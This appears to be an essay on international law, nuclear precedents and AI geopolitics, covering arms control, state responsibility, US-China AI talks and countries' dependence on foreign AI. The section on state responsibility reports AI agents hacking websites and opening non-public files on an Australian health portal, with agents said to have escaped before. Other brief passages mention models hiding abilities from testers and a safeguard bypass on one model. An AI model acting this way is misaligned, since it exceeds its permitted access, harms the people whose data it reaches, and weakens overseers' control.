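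Some strong states have obeyed international rulings that went against their interests. In 2002 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon. Nigeria had troops there, a much larger army than Cameroon's and an interest in the oil nearby, but it withdrew and completed the handover in 2008. Although the United States had nuclear weapons, it lifted its steel tariffs in 2003 after it lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American goods.

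Other cases support Thompson. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken the law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A powerful state can thus escape a rule without violence by disabling the institution that applies it.

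Together, these cases contradict the claim that law constrains only states that others can force to comply. A state obeys partly because of what it needs from others, so a nuclear-armed state that trades heavily can lose more by breaking the law than an isolated state without nuclear weapons. But the sceptics are right that this pressure weakens when a government thinks its security is at stake.

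### What the bomb does and does not change in law

Thompson writes that nuclear weapons make a state "an effective lawyer" in a court that doesn't exist. The joke treats three effects as one. A state may have a legal right that others lack. It may be immune from forcible enforcement because nobody dares to attempt it. Or it may accept a limit because its rival accepts the same one.

Formal privileges for strong states are much older than nuclear weapons. Gerry Simpson, in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), calls the practice "legalised hegemony" and traces it to the Congress of Vienna in 1815. The veto that five states hold in the Security Council is the clearest example today. Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the veto cannot have been a reward for having nuclear weapons. The People's Republic of China tested a bomb in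 1964 but did not take China's seat from the government in Taiwan until 1971.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives a privilege to states that already had nuclear weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty gave them a right to civilian nuclear technology and committed all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

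A state cannot become a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building a bomb now. India first tested a device in 1974 and remains outside the treaty, as do Israel and Pakistan. But India gained some of the benefits of recognition in 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology agreed, under American pressure, to sell it civilian equipment despite its weapons. India's growing importance as a market and an ally probably helped at least as much as its arsenal, since Pakistan also had an arsenal and got no such exemption.

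North Korea shows what a state gains from immunity from force when it has no legal privileges. Members may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other members disputed this reading but never formally decided whether North Korea had left.

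Excluding a state from cooperation works only as long as no important country makes an exception. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council ordered sanctions but did not authorise force, partly because of the bomb. The sanctions made North Korea a near-complete outlaw in Hathaway and Shapiro's sense. They badly hurt its economy but did not make it disarm. They weakened when Russia began buying North Korean ammunition, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

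### The courts and the bomb

In 1996 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the use of nuclear weapons. It found no rule that specifically authorises their use and no complete ban on it. By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, it held that their use would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake.

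Three of the seven dissenters voted no because they wanted a complete ban, while others rejected the paragraph for different reasons, so the vote did not simply divide supporters of nuclear weapons from opponents. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

The exception comes close to meaning that the law no longer binds a state that might cease to exist. But it concerns use in self-defence, the one purpose for which the historical record suggests nuclear threats are believable. It gives no support to a nuclear state that wants a province or a trade concession.

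In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and the other six did not agree to appear. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight over Britain, and the president cast the deciding vote. The court reasoned that Britain could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed its conduct, although their disagreement about disarmament was widely known.

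The cases failed because of how international courts work, and nuclear weapons may have made some judges more cautious. Any state, nuclear-armed or not, can stay out of the ICJ by withholding consent, and Britain had consented despite its arsenal. The result therefore doesn't prove that no court can constrain a nuclear power.

The International Criminal Court puts more pressure on leaders because it tries individuals. It issued a warrant for President Putin in March 2023, and he stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August because South Africa, as a member of the court, had a duty to arrest him. In 2024 he visited Mongolia, which is also a member, and nobody arrested him. He suffered the embarrassment of missing the summit despite Russia's nuclear arsenal, and Mongolia's dependence on Russian fuel probably explains its failure to arrest him better than fear of nuclear attack does.

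Great powers are also trying to turn this partial immunity into a privilege. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* lists limiting the ICC's reach among their few areas of agreement. Their joint declaration refers to the immunity of officials and to misuse of the court's jurisdiction, according to Lebanon24's summary of an analysis in Responsible Statecraft. None of the three countries belongs to the court, but their decision to spend part of a rare summit on it suggests that they do not regard its decisions as harmless.

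### Limits that rivals accept together

The United States and Russia limited their nuclear forces for about fifty years, although neither could have forced the other to comply. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Each side kept to its limits because the other could detect a breach and respond, which is consistent with Goldsmith and Posner's theory.

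These treaties depended on measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside, although only the SS-20 was illegal. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, so they did not need to open the missiles or trust the Soviet Union.

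Treaties that limit rival states' weapons end when one side stops wanting them. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. When that treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in half a century, as Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* notes.

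A replacement is difficult because the United States wants China to join. AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* cites estimates of 5,420 Russian warheads, 5,042 American and 620 Chinese. A common ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, while equal percentage cuts would keep it far behind permanently. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China wants Russia and the United States to make large cuts first. In Shenzhen, the three leaders agreed only to hold talks on nuclear risks and proliferation, and they set no date and made no commitment to cut their arsenals.

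A common limit on AI computing power would also be difficult to set, because the United States appears to have several times as much as China. A limit at the American level would not restrain China, and one at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up most of its lead.

### What would carry over to AI?

A treaty that gave some states special rights over AI would need a way to identify those states. The NPT had an easy test, which was whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. AI has no comparable event, and governments have not agreed on a test that would define an "AI-weapon state".

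Computing power is the most obvious measure for a treaty to use. The European Union already presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with about a twenty-seventh of the computing power. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models, and one that fell every year would eventually cover universities and small firms. Governments could instead test what models can do, but they would have to give foreign inspectors access to their best systems, and a developer might hide some of its model's abilities.

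A cut-off date would be simpler, but states without leading models would have little reason to accept it. Most NPT members renounced nuclear weapons they did not have and, in most cases, did not want. An AI treaty on the same pattern would require these states to give up a technology with obvious civilian uses.

Verification is harder too, because inspectors who count chips still don't know what a government is doing with them. In the earlier calculation, partners with only an even chance of detecting a breach exert half the pressure they would if detection were certain. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers studying the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They add that AI may change substantially during negotiations. They conclude that AI researchers should help develop new methods of verification. They also suggest that confidence-building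 measures, such as sharing information, may be possible sooner than agreed limits.

Private companies build the leading models and treaties mostly bind states, but this obstacle seems smaller than writers on AI sometimes suggest. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws that bind their own companies, and international inspectors have visited thousands of commercial chemical plants. But a treaty cannot rely on the companies' own promises. Google, for example, pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed the pledge in February 2025 (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, “war”?*).

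In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, distinguishes three effects AI might have on international law as a whole: development, displacement and destruction. Development is the familiar case in which a new technology raises questions that existing rules do not answer, and states clarify or add to the rules.

Displacement would change how law works. Governments might use AI to draft treaties, predict court rulings or search satellite images for violations. Better monitoring could strengthen the law by raising the chance of catching a breach. But the countries with the best AI would also know the most about other countries' breaches and could choose which to publish.

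Maas uses "destruction" to mean that AI might erode the legal order. States could repeatedly fail to agree on rules for AI, which would discredit the attempt. AI might also give powerful states new ways to get what they want alone, so they would see less reason to bargain. The earlier calculation represented this second effect by halving the need for cooperation, and the effect doesn't depend on anyone fearing the state with the AI.

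For now, this danger is mostly hypothetical, even for the leader. The United States gets its best chips from Taiwan and sells its AI around the world, so other countries still have much they could withhold. China needs export markets and foreign equipment. If AI and robots let one country produce nearly everything at home, it could ignore most trade sanctions, and international law would constrain it much less than it has constrained any nuclear power. Countries that still depended on foreign goods, money or AI could still be sanctioned, even for breaking rules that the leader no longer followed.

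### Could a state lawfully attack an AI project?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. They usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid on the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

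Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, arguing that an Iraqi bomb would threaten its existence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspections. The Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but Israel never paid any, and the Council imposed no sanctions.

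Governments were much more divided over Iran. Israel attacked in June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites and told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Critics answered that no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, and that American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Some defenders argued that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since they exchanged missiles in 2024, so Israel did not need to show that a new attack was coming. The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while many other governments condemned the strikes.

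The wider campaign of 2026 reopened the dispute. Thompson notes that some accuse the United States of breaking international law, while others point to Iran's support for terrorist networks. This debate, which he calls pointless, matters for the next case because unwritten law can change if states repeatedly do something and others accept it. The strikes have weakened the rule against preventive attack, but so many governments protested that it is hard to say a new rule has replaced it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said in September that Trump and Xi agreed Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, but this does not show that they agree on when to use force.

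An attack on an AI project would have an even weaker legal basis than the bombing of Iran. Iran had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors' findings showed that it had broken a rule, though this gave no one a right to bomb it. No treaty forbids a state to build superintelligence, so the owner of a data centre may not have broken any rule.

A better argument from lawyers who favour a broad right of self-defence is that an attack can count as imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. A government might say that it could not defend itself once its rival had superintelligence, but it would still need good evidence that the rival intended to attack. Fear of a worse bargaining position, which explains preventive war in Fearon's theory, does not legally justify an attack.

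The legal position also depends on what the saboteur does. The steps that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose would probably rank as follows.

| Action against an AI project | Probable legal position | What the victim may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on it | The Charter does not ban it, though it is usually a crime in the victim's country | Prosecute spies and expel diplomats |
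| Secretly spoiling a training run | Probably illegal interference, but lawyers disagree | Take countermeasures without force, once it knows who did it |
| Destroying computers or power supplies with a cyberweapon | A use of force if the damage resembles that of a bomb | Take countermeasures, and use force if the damage is grave enough |
| Striking the data centre with missiles | A use of force and almost certainly an armed attack | Use necessary and proportionate force |

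The law therefore favours the country that is ahead. A rival that struck first would give that country a right to use force in return. Governments could change this by agreeing in advance to let each other shut down certain AI projects, because consent makes many otherwise illegal acts lawful. However, a country that believed it was ahead would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

AI might also affect how governments decide whether an attack has occurred. Erskine and Miller distinguish systems that advise leaders on going to war from automated defences that would respond by themselves, for instance to a cyberattack. They think debates about AI on the battlefield have drawn attention away from both. An automated defence that wrongly classified a fault or a private company's agent as a foreign attack could start a war without any official judging whether Article 51 of the UN Charter,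 which covers self-defence, applied.

### When does a state answer for a company's AI?

*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. One agent opened non-public files on the portal, which is for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If an American soldier had done this on duty, the United States would have been responsible. It is less clear whether the United States is responsible when the agent belongs to a private company like OpenAI.

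The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up the standard rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials, private bodies that exercise government powers, and people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct it later adopts as its own. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that even paying and arming the rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. To be responsible for their conduct, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations.

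By that standard, the United States is not responsible for the break-in at the portal merely because OpenAI is American or sells models to the US government. It would be different if a US agency had told OpenAI to get the files, or had run the agent itself. The test is harder to apply when an agent acts on its own, because perhaps no person directed the intrusion. This should matter little if a government agency runs the agent, since a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. A government would also have difficulty avoiding responsibility by blaming software it chose to run.

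A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters, which the court concluded Albania must have known about. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for damage to American farms caused by fumes from a private Canadian smelter.

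It is unsettled how far this duty applies to computer networks. The United States could argue that it did not know what OpenAI's agent would do. That defence weakens with each similar incident, because a government that knows a company's agents have escaped before has more reason to require safeguards. Australia could ask for information and a promise of better controls, and prosecute under its own law. It could not claim self-defence, because opening files falls far short of an armed attack.

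The same facts could be far more dangerous between hostile nuclear powers. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The rules on responsibility do not help much in the first hours, when nobody knows who controlled the agent.

### What the United States and China have agreed

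During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives much the same account as the White House, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and says both leaders agreed to use the term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

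The United States and China agreed to an AI incident channel, but neither defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The same article quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States evidently wanted a channel without accepting common rules.

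The Chinese account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) hoped the channel would go further. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November dialogue would discuss, called for China and the United States to define "major risk" together and to set rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what would follow if it did not. Such rules would oblige the two governments to use the channel, which otherwise only gives them an opportunity to talk. A Chinese negotiator told the account that the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November.

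Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

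The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations than that agreement, but nobody has explained whether a commander must approve every strike or could approve a whole campaign once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

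This promise has little legal force. An oral promise can bind a state that intends to be bound, but one side's description on television is poor evidence that both sides intended this. The promise may still have some effect, because both governments have their own reasons to keep commanders rather than software in charge of war. In Goldsmith and Posner's terms, their interests may coincide, in which case the agreement would be easy to keep and would restrain neither government much. It also did not slow the competition over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad.

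The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. Such arrangements can be fragile. The two governments agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on avoiding naval and air accidents. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An accident near Taiwan would have been especially dangerous during those twenty months.

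A duty to report would be harder to suspend quietly. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to write a convention that obliges states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union had kept silent until Swedish instruments detected the fallout, so it already knew that silence would not work. An AI agent leaves no such evidence of its country of origin. A government whose company or army lost control of one might reasonably hope that nobody would find out, but the duty would still require it to report the incident.

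## What happens to governments that depend on another country's AI?

Most governments do not build frontier AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing (cited in Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Other countries mostly rent their AI or download it. If Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, they could still become rich and well armed, but they would be vulnerable if a supplier cut them off.

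### How quickly a supplier can cut each link

An army or hospital that uses a foreign model relies on a chain of suppliers to make the chips, run them in a data centre, train and keep improving the model, and let the user connect to it.

| Link | Who can cut it | How soon it hurts | What the dependent state could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | The company, or its government by ordering the company to stop | Within hours | Switch to another company's model or an open-weight one |
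| Updates | The company or its government | Over months, as other models improve | Keep using the old model |
| Model weights | The owner, by refusing to supply a copy | At once without a copy, hardly at all with one | Run any copy it already has |
| Data centres | The host country, or whoever supplies the chips | At once if they are abroad, more slowly if they are at home | Move the most important work elsewhere |
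| Chips | The United States, Taiwan and the few countries that make the equipment | Over months or years | Use its existing chips for longer |

Cloud access is the easiest link to cut because the user has no copy of the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the weights of the leading American models usually stay on servers in the United States, and users abroad connect to them remotely.

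A chip embargo works much more slowly. A country that received no new chips would keep its old ones, but if the world's computing capacity went on doubling every seven months, the country's share of it would fall by about 70 per cent in a year. Losing updates would have a similar effect. If AI capability doubled every four months, a model without updates would be one-eighth as capable as the best after a year.

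Even a data centre in its own country gives a government less control than it might expect. The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced American chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

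The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the operator starts using them for such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States cannot easily take the chips back, but it can refuse to let the operator buy more. A Brazilian company that owns its chips may therefore still need American permission to choose its customers.

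### The American suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, DW reported. The public could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

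Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Foreign governments and companies therefore lost access to Anthropic's best models but could still use older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, reportedly from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government included no detailed evidence in its letter to the company.

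Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require licences for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

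Both uses were new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

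These legal doubts did little to help foreign governments, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court case can take months. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

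Close allies had no more influence than anyone else during those 18 days. The British government asked for an exemption, and the White House told it there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union (EU) had to negotiate with the White House about a product that a private company wanted to sell it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

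In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the suspension the arrival of the long-feared "kill switch". It noted that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order by President Trump. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) rejected the idea that the United States had deliberately used a kill switch against Europe.

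Christakis is probably right about the motive. Americans lost access too, and Washington does not seem to have demanded anything from Europe in return, so the suspension was not an attempt to coerce Europe. But a hospital or cyber defence team that loses its AI suffers the same harm whatever the reason. The suspension showed that one American minister could cut off every ally in an evening, and that even Britain could not get an exception.

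Washington kept control over access afterwards. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported that in July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) described similar decisions about which NATO allies could use the models best at cyberattacks.

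### How Britain and France responded to American control of the bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that the two countries would go on working together after the war. Most members of Congress had never heard of the promise. In July 1946 they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain.

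Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the US Congress changed the law and the two countries began to share designs again. Britain's success gave the Americans a reason to cooperate, although the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had also made them more eager for help from allies.

Britain then became dependent again because it could not afford its own long-range missile. It planned to buy Skybolt, an American bomber-launched missile, but the United States cancelled it in 1962 after poor tests and rising costs. The decision threatened to make Britain's bombers obsolete, although, as in June 2026, the Americans were not trying to punish Britain.

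At Nassau that December, Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. Britain built the submarines and warheads itself. It assigned the force to NATO but could use it alone when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. A British prime minister can still fire Polaris's American replacement, Trident, without asking Washington, but Britain needs American help to maintain the missiles. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, estimated that the force would probably last months rather than years if that help ended completely.

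France refused a similar offer from Kennedy in January 1963. President de Gaulle wanted a force that no ally could veto, so France built its own bombers, missiles and submarines. But it still bought 12 American tanker aircraft to refuel its first nuclear bombers.

The United States also refused to let France's nuclear weapons programme buy some of the most powerful American computers. In 1966 France started the Plan Calcul, a national programme to build up its own computer industry, but the industry never caught up with the American leader, IBM. France's bomb only had to be able to destroy cities, however good American bombs became, whereas its computers had to compete with American machines that improved every year.

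A government that wants its own AI should consider whether the model must keep improving to do its job. A modest model might be good enough to sort medical records for many years, but one that defends networks has to keep up with whatever the attackers are using.

### Building

The American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. It hopes for €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment, a total of about $35 billion, which is about 5 per cent of what the five American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

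The EU also has a broader plan for chips, data centres and software, with a target of €422 billion over ten years, or about $49 billion a year. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from.

Other countries have smaller programmes. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories, but it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so still depends on the United States. South Korea's government says the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In Britain, Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a British model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*).

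The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. Germany had the longest construction times in the comparison and ranked last, so faster permits and grid connections might help it as much as a large subsidy.

### Buying under conditions

An AI version of the Nassau agreement would give a government a copy of the weights to run in its own data centres, and a guarantee that it could keep using them during a dispute. This would cost far less than developing a frontier model. Britain paid a surcharge of only 5 per cent on its Polaris missiles towards their development. AISI's tests of the Astra models showed that running a finished model is also cheap.

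Getting the supplier to agree is harder. A company would worry about someone stealing its weights from a foreign data centre, and the US government would worry about losing control. The November rule removed an unenforced American control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic shows how quickly the US government could block a particular sale. The copy would also become outdated, and without a promise of updates, the buyer might have secure access to only a mediocre model after two years.

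### Sheltering under an ally

The United States offers its partners a place in Pax Silica, a group it launched in 2025 to secure supplies for AI. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, proposed going further with Britain and Australia by using AUKUS, their existing security pact with the United States, to make them trusted partners in frontier AI. The United Arab Emirates has chosen this kind of alignment and is working with the United States to develop a five-gigawatt AI campus on its soil. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers this a strategic choice made from a position of strength.

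Another country's protection does not guarantee a government's AI supplies. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the new export rule on the same day. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to two of the signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. It also makes it harder for chip designers based in Israel, another signatory, to have their chips made.

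An ally may also have to give up other partners. Brookings reports that Reuters saw a draft American letter warning that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems aimed mainly at a Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover a purely European and Asian project. Nobody outside the US government knows whether it will send the letter.

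### Pooling

After the June suspension, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the most expensive work, such as training large models, while each controls how it uses them. In its view, a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but it expects the most plausible existing programmes to provide only tens of billions.

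Governments that pool their efforts also have to decide who controls the result. In 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to develop nuclear weapons together, but de Gaulle ended the arrangement in 1958 because he wanted a French bomb. European governments still compete over where to put the computers for AI and which company will lead. A French ministry that used a shared data centre in Germany would also depend on Germany, though that may worry it less than depending on the United States.

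In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led the statement, which Britain did not sign. Some campaigners want middle powers to form a coalition and use trade restrictions against any country trying to build superintelligence. To be effective, the coalition would need to withhold something that the United States and China could not soon replace.

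### Relying on open-weight models

Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest protection against a sudden cutoff. Nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a government's own computers, and the best of these models are only months behind the leading models. But many of them are Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes, and their developers could stop publishing new ones. A government might also fear hidden flaws in a model that controlled its power grid.

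American policy also affects countries that rely on Chinese models as a fallback. If the November rule cut the Chinese developer Moonshot off from all its overseas computing, the company might need more than a year between major releases instead of about six months, according to a source quoted in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026). If the rule works as Washington intends, Chinese models may fall further behind American ones.

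### What dependent states can withhold

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies chipmaking materials, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI processors need. If the three countries stopped these exports together, the American AI industry would have great difficulty growing.

But an embargo on chip-making machines would take months or years to have its full effect, because existing factories would keep running. The June suspension, by contrast, took effect in an evening and ended within three weeks. Threatening an embargo is therefore more useful for deterring a long cutoff than for ending a short one. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts. Brookings advises against using these exports as a threat at all, because this would invite the confrontation that dependent states want to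 avoid.

Energy gives countries some influence because AI companies want electricity quickly. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the best places to build data centres, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. These alternatives limit what any one host country can demand before construction. The host's influence grows afterwards, because the company cannot move a finished data centre and the host can cut off its electricity.

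The EU can also restrict access to its market. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. It can fine the model's developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

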